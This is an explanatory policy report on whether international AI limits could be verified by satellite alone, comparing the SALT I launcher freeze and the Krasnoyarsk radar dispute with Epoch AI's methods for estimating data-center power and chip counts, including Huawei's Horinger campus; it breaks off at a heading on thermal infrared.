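# AI limits that could be verified by remote observation alone

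## What satellites can check and what an AI limit restricts

An AI limit verifiable by remote observation is a restriction on AI development that one country could check in another with satellites and similar sensors, without sending anyone in. Such limits are modeled on nuclear arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, and each side counted the other's launchers with its own satellites. Whether AI offers anything as easy to count depends mostly on hardware. The most capable models need very large numbers of specialized chips, a big site full of those chips needs as much electricity as a city, and the buildings that house them show up in satellite photographs.

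Such limits are politically appealing because states seem to mind remote checking least. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts, and the agreements of the early 1970s avoided the problem by relying on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and ordinary intelligence work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the first few US-Soviet treaties were verified only in this way. It quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the 2010 New START talks, as calling the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites "one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement". Inspectors in a data center would be close to trade secrets and perhaps military ones, so states could easily raise the old objection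 again.

### Three levels of checking

In treaties, "national technical means" are the equipment a state uses to check an agreement by observing another state from outside its territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists photographic satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union would run these systems with or without a treaty because they supply basic intelligence. In the 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems or defeat them by hiding its forces, though the agreements did not define what counted as hiding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for AI, borrows the 1972 wording.

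Two further levels of checking need the observed state's help. The state can supply data about itself, as the superpowers began to do in 1979 with a simple table of weapon numbers in the SALT II treaty. It can also admit inspectors, as both superpowers did on their own territory starting with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Supplied data has some value even when it is false. In Baker's example, if Russia misreported how many missiles it had at each base, a visit to a single base could expose the lie, whereas exposing a false national total would require knowing about most of the bases. An agreement verified by remote observation alone lacks this advantage.

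The practice of sorting AI checks by the cooperation they require comes from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which divides ten methods into national technical means, access-dependent methods (inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers) and hardware-dependent methods (chips that report their own location or use). The first category includes satellites, but also whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. These other sources may well reveal cheating, but no government can count on an informant coming forward, and a state that makes its own chips leaves no customs record of them. Remote observation in the strict sense excludes these sources and requires no inspectors, on-site equipment or data from the observed state.

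Some arrangements fall between the levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a successor to New START under which each side would open its silo doors as the other's satellites passed over. No foreigner would enter the country, but the scheme would work only while the observed state cooperated. Public knowledge of American data centers similarly depends on disclosure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites, uses building permits, air-quality permits and company statements as well as satellite images. A government that wanted to hide its sites could keep such permits and statements from being published, so satellites could probably establish less about a closed country than the published figures for American sites suggest.

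What states can check has shaped what they agree to restrict. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which the United States and the Soviet Union could both detect from afar. Underground tests stayed legal, partly because the two countries could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. An AI agreement without inspectors would also leave out activities that can't be detected remotely. Judging how much that omission matters requires knowing which physical things AI capability depends on.

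### From chips to capability

Chips need power and cooling, they deliver computation over time, and algorithms turn that computation into capability.

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI sets that at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, in the 8-bit number format that most large training runs appear to use.

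Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so large AI data centers have rows of fans and cooling units outside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Analysts use this equipment to estimate a site's power in megawatts. IT power is the electrical power available to the computers. Facility power also includes cooling and losses, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 20 to 50% higher. Both are normally stated as capacity, the most a site can use. Draw is what the site uses at a given moment, and Epoch AI estimates that it averages 60 to 80% of capacity because some machines are idle or under maintenance.

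The opening stage of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how the units fit together. SpaceX disclosed about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes to mean the power of the servers. From there:

- 210 MW ÷ 110,000 chips = about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, server included
- 210 MW × 1.14 for other computing equipment = 239 MW of IT power
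- 239 MW × 1.4, Epoch AI's default ratio for operators outside the big cloud companies = about 335 MW of facility power

Those chips amount to 278,000 H100-equivalents, or a little under 1,200 per megawatt of IT power.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, or speed multiplied by time. At peak, 278,000 H100-equivalents perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If they manage a third of that in practice, which is a rough assumption, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just over six days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below that total, including some that advanced the frontier.

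Time can stand in for chips. A tenth of the same cluster, with 24 megawatts of IT power, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine weeks. So a cap on power restricts how fast a developer can compute, and restricts the size of a training run only if something else limits how long the run may last. (The nine weeks cover one training run and none of the experiments that lead up to it, which also take chips.)

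Satellites cannot observe improvements in algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained per operation, so when it doubles, a developer needs half the training compute for the same result. It has been rising quickly, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models from different years on one scale of capability, gives a rate somewhat above earlier estimates. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which is called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Better methods at either stage raise capability without adding cooling equipment that a satellite could see.

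### The largest sites at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest known AI data centers by IT power are these; the last column is simple division.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
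| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

All five are in the United States. The figures are approximate. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

Amazon's site has a quarter more power than Oracle's but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's own Trainium chips deliver less per megawatt. A limit in megawatts would therefore allow Oracle more computing capacity than Amazon, and it would loosen for everyone as chips improved, even if algorithms did not change. It also matters whether the limit counts IT power or facility power. Abilene is below a gigawatt by IT power, but Epoch AI's usual ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 put its facility power at roughly 990 to 1,150 megawatts, so a ban on "gigawatt" data centers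 might or might not cover it.

*In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026) puts Colossus 2's facility power capacity at about 1,680 megawatts. Even at 60% of capacity, the site would draw about 1,000 megawatts, while the city of San Diego averages some 800. Winer also relays a statement by Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, on December 6, 2026, that the site's IT power would roughly double within about 30 days, which would mean some 2,500 megawatts. That goal exceeds the 2,263 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives for the biggest planned site on its list, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, in 2028. Musk's timetables deserve some doubt, but the general pace does not. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If negotiators set a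 threshold just above the largest existing site, ordinary sites will reach it fairly soon.

### Three questions for every proposed limit

A limit that is to work without inspectors has to pass on three counts:

1. Can outsiders see the restricted thing and count it?
2. Would they find a violation early enough to respond?
3. Does the restricted thing still determine what AI systems can do?

Counting data centers by satellite requires an agreed definition of what counts as one, as well as good images. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 on each side but never defined which warheads counted, so, as the Congressional Research Service explains, each government declared its own number and neither could confirm the other's. "Data center" is also hard to define. Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, with 10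 kilometers as a rule of thumb, whether or not a network connects them. That definition is sensible for a database, but in a treaty it would give a developer a reason to put the second half of a cluster 11 kilometers away so that it counted as a separate site.

Satellites cannot observe some other things, whatever unit the limit uses. An image of a building does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues accept that national technical means do poorly against software violations and determined concealment. For hidden sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly recommends satellite and infrared images mainly in combination with inspections.

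In 1970s arms control, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. The Reagan administration later wanted to catch minor violations too, because unanswered cheating was politically damaging. An AI agreement without inspectors could hardly meet this stricter test, because estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4, so a site 10% over its cap would look the same as one at its cap.

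The looser test is more promising, provided that observers notice the construction. Land clearing for Colossus 2 began by late February 2025, and the first 239 megawatts were in place by mid-October, nearly eight months later. The largest sites generally go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A rival that notices the construction early can protest or start building its own site before the violator's is running. If it notices only the finished site, it has lost all of that time, and by the arithmetic above a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be over within a week. Wasil and colleagues ask that a warning come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, which for data centers means finding them before the chips arrive.

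AI differs most from missiles on the question about capability. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP and everyone complies. Once algorithmic efficiency has doubled, a developer can stay within the limit and build what would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement was signed, and satellite images will still show compliance.

Negotiators could try to limit something closer to capability itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and pause at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Unlike a cap on megawatts, such a limit would account for better algorithms, because they lower the loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't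 reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds. A more basic problem for an agreement without inspectors is that only the company that trained the model can measure the loss, so other governments would have to trust the figure it reports.

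## The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty permanently limited defenses against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze launchers for those missiles for five years while negotiators worked on a more complete agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* mentions intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The choice of what to limit depended a good deal on what satellites could count.

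### The terms

In Article I of the Interim Agreement, each side agreed not to start building additional fixed, land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. Most of these launchers were silos, shafts in the ground that each hold one missile ready to fire. An agreed statement let each side finish launchers under "active construction" on the day of signing. The Department of State (1972) added in its letter sending the agreements to the president that neither side could resume construction it had suspended earlier.

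The agreement sets no number for land-based launchers. The United States had 1,054 and was building none. The Department of State estimated the Soviet total, finished and unfinished, at about 1,618. Because the agreement froze whatever existed, the negotiators didn't have to agree on a figure, but each side had to rely on its own count of what the other had on signing day. The freeze constrained the Soviet Union, which had been adding about 200 ICBMs a year during the talks.

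The agreement set numerical limits on submarine missile launchers. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. To go beyond 656 tubes for the United States or 740 for the Soviet Union, each had to retire an older launcher for every new one. The agreement did not cover bombers, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out.

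The two sides also agreed not to convert silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, but they could not agree on what a heavy missile was, so the United States announced its own definition. They did agree that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15%. This limit was still open to dispute, because a silo 15% wider holds 32% more, while one that is also 15% deeper holds 52% more. The SALT II agreement of 1979 settled the point by capping the increase in volume at 32%.

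Article V leaves verification to each side's own national technical means. According to the Department of State, its ban on interference covered a satellite in orbit. Its ban on "deliberate concealment measures" did not require either side to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always worked on submarines under a roof could presumably continue. The American delegation seems to have worried about this, because six days before the signing it put on record that it considered the article important for submarines fitting out or at berth.

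The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) has the same three clauses. Garwin and Sagdeev credit it with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means and banning interference with them. The treaty let each side defend two areas, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area per side. Article VI required any new radar for early warning of a missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could also help guide interceptors in a nationwide defense.

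Complaints under both agreements went to a Standing Consultative Commission, which could not issue verdicts. When one side raised a suspicious observation, the other could explain it if it wished.

### Why the launcher was the unit

The 1972 freeze limited missile launchers, even though warheads do the damage in a nuclear war. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a Congressional Research Service paper, attributes this choice partly to the limits of monitoring. An observer could detect raw materials arriving at a missile factory and workers changing shifts, but could not tell what the factory made without seeing the product leave. Once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell how many warheads it carried.

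A silo, unlike a missile, is in the same place in every photograph. Limiting silos also mattered militarily, because a missile can't be fired quickly without a launcher. The number of silos was therefore roughly the number of ICBMs a country could fire at once. The possibility of reloading weakened this limit. Some Soviet missiles rose clear of the silo before their engines fired, which left the silo usable, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly Soviet crews could load another missile. SALT II banned rapid reloading systems and stocks of spare missiles at launch sites.

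Mobile missiles are harder to count than silos. An analyst can add up silos from photographs taken weeks apart because silos don't move. If a launcher is on a truck or a train, two photographs may show two launchers or the same one twice, and a launcher under trees or in a tunnel may appear in neither. The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs for this reason, but the Soviet Union refused on the grounds that neither side had any. The United States withdrew the demand and issued a non-binding statement that it would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. In December 1987 the Soviet Union deployed its first SS-24 missiles on trains.

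### Warheads multiplied inside the frozen silos

By 1972 the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The Interim Agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles. The Department of State told the president that converting silos for the new Minuteman III missile, and submarines for the new Poseidon, was "not prohibited". So at least the United States knew when it signed that the freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

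The American silos show how large the gap was. According to Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, in mid-1975 they held 450 Minuteman IIs, 550 Minuteman IIIs and 54 Titan IIs, which adds up to the same 1,054 as before. But a Minuteman III could carry three warheads:

- 550 Minuteman IIIs × 3 = 1,650 warheads
- 440 Minuteman IIs × 1 = 440 (ten others carried radio transmitters instead)
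- 54 Titan IIs × 1 = 54
- total = 2,144

With one warhead per missile, those silos would have held 1,044. The count of launchers was exactly the same in both cases.

The Soviet Union started later but added more warheads. Norris and Cochran put its strategic warheads at 2,550 in 1972 and 8,716 in 1982. Bombers account for hardly any of the increase, as there were 157 in both years, and the number of land-based launchers fell, to 1,398 by the end of 1979. The American total rose from about 7,900 to about 10,500 over the same decade. Missiles account for all of that growth, as they carried about 4,000 warheads at the end of 1972 and about 7,100 at the end of 1982.

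The Soviet figures are uncertain. Neither Norris and Cochran nor American intelligence knew how many warheads each Soviet missile actually carried, so Norris and Cochran assumed the maximum. The Defense Department's public estimates were lower, at about 7,000 Soviet warheads at the start of 1981, compared with about 7,500 in Norris and Cochran.

### Counting by type in SALT II

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) dealt with the problem through a counting rule. If either side had ever tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever was inside it. The treaty also counted all the ICBM launchers in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed. Each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, at most 820 of them for ICBMs. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing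 type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type.

This worked because missile tests are hard to hide. Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, told the Senate that a new weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before anyone could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. Radar could follow the warheads as they separated. The weight a missile could carry was harder to establish, because that required the radio signals it sent during flight, which Soviet engineers often encoded. SALT II banned encoding "whenever such denial impedes verification", but the two sides still had to argue about which encoding the ban covered.

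The rule limited warheads without anyone opening a silo, but the limit was high. At full strength the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s, or 818 launchers in total, two below the limit on launchers. The treaty listed these missiles with ten, six and four warheads respectively, so together they could carry 5,840. The rule could also overcount. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three. Lowenthal calculated that if a later treaty limited warheads and applied the tested maximum, the 550 Minuteman IIIs would count as 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. That would also have given countries a reason to fill every missile to the maximum, since the warheads would be counted anyway.

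Neither country ratified SALT II, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Satellites could fairly easily count silos in known missile fields. Finding a large, unannounced structure was harder, and the best-known case is the radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. An American satellite first detected it in July 1983, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported in 1985. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) said the photographs came from a routine sweep. The radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast, across Soviet territory, so it broke the ABM Treaty's rule on both location and direction.

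The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) dates the start of construction to a decade earlier, in about 1979. American satellites had therefore missed a building at least ten stories high for roughly four years. The best satellites could make out objects four inches across, so the sharpness of the images was not the problem. The 1985 report attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. Cloud is a plausible cause, but the Arctic night is not, because Krasnoyarsk is well south of the Arctic Circle and has daylight all year. It probably mattered more that the United States had a vast territory to cover and no particular reason to look there.

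The dispute that followed took longer than the detection:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1983 | An American satellite detects the radar |
| 1984 | The Reagan administration calls it "almost certainly" a violation |
| February 1985 | The administration calls it a definite violation |
| December 1986 | A Soviet official concedes the violation in an internal note |
| October 1987 | The Soviet Union halts construction |
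| September 1989 | Mikhail Gorbachev promises to dismantle the radar without conditions |
| October 1989 | Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admits the violation in public |
| May 1990 | Dismantling begins |

For most of this time the Soviet government maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Katayev (1986) recorded in the internal note that the Americans had received this explanation many times, and that the radar did contradict Article VI. Another Soviet paper, *On the Krasnoyarsk Radar*, answered the charge with complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain. When Moscow offered to dismantle the station, it first asked the United States to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. Dismantling started only in the spring of 1990, according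 to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), almost seven years after the first photograph.

The satellites did well enough by the standard of the 1970s, which was to detect violations in time to respond. In 1985 American officials expected the radar to start operating in 1987, about four years after the satellites detected it. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in the mid-1980s that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. The rule also made violations easier to detect because it concerned things a photograph could show. The two governments could argue for years about the radar's purpose, but not about its location or the direction it faced.

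The same delays would be much more serious for AI. If detection took four years, a large data center could be built and then used for more than two years before anyone found it. Satellites pass over far more often than they did in 1983, so detection would surely be faster now, but a dispute as long as the one over Krasnoyarsk would outlast several generations of AI models.

### Silos and data centers compared

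Five features made launchers countable, and a large AI data center shares them unevenly.

| Feature | Missile silo | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | Yes, with cooling equipment that satellites can photograph |
| Fixed | Yes | The building is, but trucks can move the chips |
| Slow to build | Yes | Less so: the first part of Colossus 2 was ready within eight months of land clearing |
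| Single-purpose | Yes | No: the same chips train models and serve customers |
| Needed in large numbers | Yes | No: one site can train a leading model |

The last two rows are the most troublesome. A silo has no civilian use, so each new one was evidence of a military program, but a new data center may be for video streaming or hospital records. Numbers determine how much cheating a treaty can survive. Ten hidden silos would have added 0.6% to the Soviet Union's land-based launchers in 1972. A hidden copy of Colossus 2 would have about 30% of the combined computing capacity of the five largest known sites. Lowenthal saw a milder form of this problem in deep cuts to nuclear forces, because the fewer weapons each side has, the fewer it needs to hide to upset the balance.

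Chips are also like warheads in that a country can replace them with better ones without changing how the building looks from above. A rule like the one in SALT II would count every data center as if it were full of the best chips its power supply can run. But the SALT II rule, agreed in 1979, relied on flight tests that the other side could watch, and new chips don't need to be tested outdoors. Copying the 1972 ban on concealment, as a draft AI treaty already does, would also help little if the exemption for current practices were included, because it would allow the roofs that already hide the chips.

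## Estimating the power of a known data center from above

An analyst can estimate a data center's power capacity from the cooling equipment outside it. The fullest public account of the technique is Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the estimates behind the group's database of large sites. The analyst must already know where the site is. Searching a whole country for unknown sites is a separate, harder problem.

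### Recognizing the equipment

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by three features in combination:

- Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row beside the building.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually a gray slab with boxes and cables on top. In China it is often inside a building, with cables coming out.

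The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data center.

The detail an analyst can see in a satellite image depends on the width of ground each pixel covers. The fans on a large cooling tower may be 5.5 meters across. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, which are too coarse to show such a fan but frequent enough to date land clearing and roofing. At 50 centimeters per pixel, the fan is 11 pixels wide, and the Federation of American Scientists considers this resolution good enough for generators, substations and main halls. Some cooling units have much smaller fans, and counting those requires a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. Companies such as Vantor and Airbus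 sell high-resolution images for hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which is expensive for a researcher, though a government can easily afford it.

### From fans to megawatts

The two commonest kinds of outdoor cooling equipment work differently. A cooling tower evaporates water, which carries away a great deal of heat. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils of refrigerant. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models, one for chillers and another for towers, that predict how much heat a unit can remove from things a satellite can see: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. The rest is short:

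- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
- facility power = IT power × peak overhead ratio

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling equipment has to remove along with the heat from the computers. The peak overhead ratio, which engineers call peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), is facility power divided by IT power at peak. It is usually 1.2 to 1.4, with the lower figure for the big cloud companies. Annual averages tend to be lower because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025.

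One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. It has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, for which the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversions, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", and a ton is 4,396 watts of heat:

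- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by only 0.6%, but both describe the equipment's rated capacity, not the heat that left the building on any particular day. Estimating the building's power from its cooling capacity adds some further uncertainty. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and facility power, so with a peak ratio of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 megawatts and its facility power between 210 and 253.

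### From megawatts to chips

When a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI works from the chips to the power, as in the calculation for Colossus 2, and trusts the result more than one from cooling equipment. Usually nobody has disclosed the number, and the calculation has to go the other way:

- number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as memory and networking, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would use 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, so 100 megawatts would support about 57,000 of them.

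Epoch AI infers which chips a data center uses from separate estimates of which company owned which chips at what time, not from the photographs. It assumes that about three months pass between a chip's sale and its use. If Microsoft opened a site by the second quarter of 2025, for example, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's B200 fills it. A wrong guess would not change the power estimate, but it could put the estimate of computing capacity off by a wide margin.

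### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI had six sources for the power of Stargate Abilene, Oracle's site in Texas, including direct reports of its capacity and estimates from cooling equipment and from chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, so the highest was 37% above the lowest. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy figure, which is near the bottom of the range, so the answer depended on the analysts' judgment of their sources as well as on the measurements.

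Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the cooling model's prediction, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat under different operating conditions. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, with predictions between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same figures, so the comparison is not an independent test. The factor of 1.4 that should cover about 80% of its IT power estimates is a safer guide.

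Misidentifying equipment can distort an estimate more than the statistical error does. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat per fan because they evaporate no water. The analysts noticed the problem because the estimate was so implausible, but they might well have believed one that was only 50% too high.

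The cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. Yet one building can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Analysts have to estimate the power of these buildings from other evidence, but they can still recognize them. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. Amazon presumably did not choose the design to avoid satellite observation, but a government could use it for that purpose if it accepted less computing per building.

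### What permits and companies supply

Permits and company statements, which a closed country could withhold, supply some of the inputs but not all of them.

| Input | Epoch AI's usual sources | Can satellites supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of cooling units | Images | Yes, if the units are outdoors |
| Number of backup generators | Images, air-quality permits | Yes |
| Power of each generator | Air-quality permits | Roughly at best |
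| Buildings planned but not begun | Permits, company statements | No |
| Type and number of chips | Company statements, ownership estimates | No |
| Who uses the site | Company statements | No |

American operators need air-quality permits because diesel generators pollute the air, and local governments often put the applications online. Not having such permits in a closed country would probably hurt forecasts more than estimates for finished buildings, since permits describe buildings that do not exist yet. Even in the United States, generator permits have become a weaker guide to a site's power, because the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for only part of their load. Epoch AI also uses permits and disclosures to check its cooling model, and most of the sites in its database are American. The model could be less accurate for Chinese-made equipment, and there would be no documents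 to check it against.

China publishes less of this material. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several of China's largest data center landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and the biggest tenant doesn't file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies. The capacity estimates are national totals, which include ordinary data centers and depend on finding them all, so the error for one located site should be far smaller.

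Company statements can also be useful, since satellite images can check some of them. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman that would be running by the third quarter of 2025. Khazna said that work on the ground had begun, and the Federation of American Scientists confirmed this from a Sentinel-2 image. In April 2025 Khazna declared the steel structures complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August. (Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".) By then the company had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. Photographs taken during construction can also show how the builders intend to arrange the racks, which the roof later hides.

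### Huawei's site at Horinger

The best test of the method in a less open country is a campus that Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, using commercial images and public documents.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North zone, Cottier and Bye found three cooling towers and a few small chillers on one roof and no cooling equipment at all on another. The roofs in the South and West zones had many more cooling units. Modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so they concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. The four remaining finished buildings had enough cooling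 for 286 megawatts of IT power.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image there seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts" beside them. Satellites of this kind record the different colors at slightly different moments, so a blade that moves in between ends up in a different place in each color. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines such signs with the state of construction to date each building:

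| Building | Zone | Judged operational | IT power added (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (expected) | 46 |

The dates are approximate because the whole history comes from seven high-resolution images. Building 4 still had a crane over it on March 5 and was running by May 12, so it could have reached full operation at any point in those ten weeks. A government with its own satellites could photograph the site much more often.

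The four buildings in the table add up to 216 megawatts, although their cooling equipment could handle 286. The estimate is lower because, according to one report, only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are occupied, and 76% of 286 is 217. That statistic, which no satellite could have supplied, lowered the estimate by about a quarter. The analysis also used Huawei documents indicating that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and a local government notice that helped date the opening of Building 2. Horinger is a test in a country that publishes less than the United States, but conditions under an unfriendly agreement could be much worse.

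Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* comes closer to those conditions. It puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 221 megawatts of IT power, using images, the cooling model and estimates of which chips were available. Epoch AI is not even sure who owns the chips, and says they possibly belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

The computing capacity at Horinger is much less certain than the power. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They consider the central figure plausible partly because it would have required 11% of all the 910Cs available by August, but this check again relies on sales estimates rather than the images.

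The choice of chip matters even more at Horinger than in the comparison of Amazon's and Oracle's sites. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, against about 1,180 at Colossus 2, so Nvidia's current chips would more than double the computing capacity of the same buildings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz warned in late 2024 that satellite images were a poor guide to the type and number of chips, and the Horinger figures support that warning.

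An imprecise estimate can still settle a question. In November 2026 Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and even the top of the confidence interval would raise that only to about 12%. Cottier and Bye had searched the main Chinese hubs and found just two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The method is good enough to show whether a located site is anywhere near the world's largest. Without something like the permit from Omaha, it is harder to say whether the estimate of 286 megawatts is correct.

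### What thermal infrared adds

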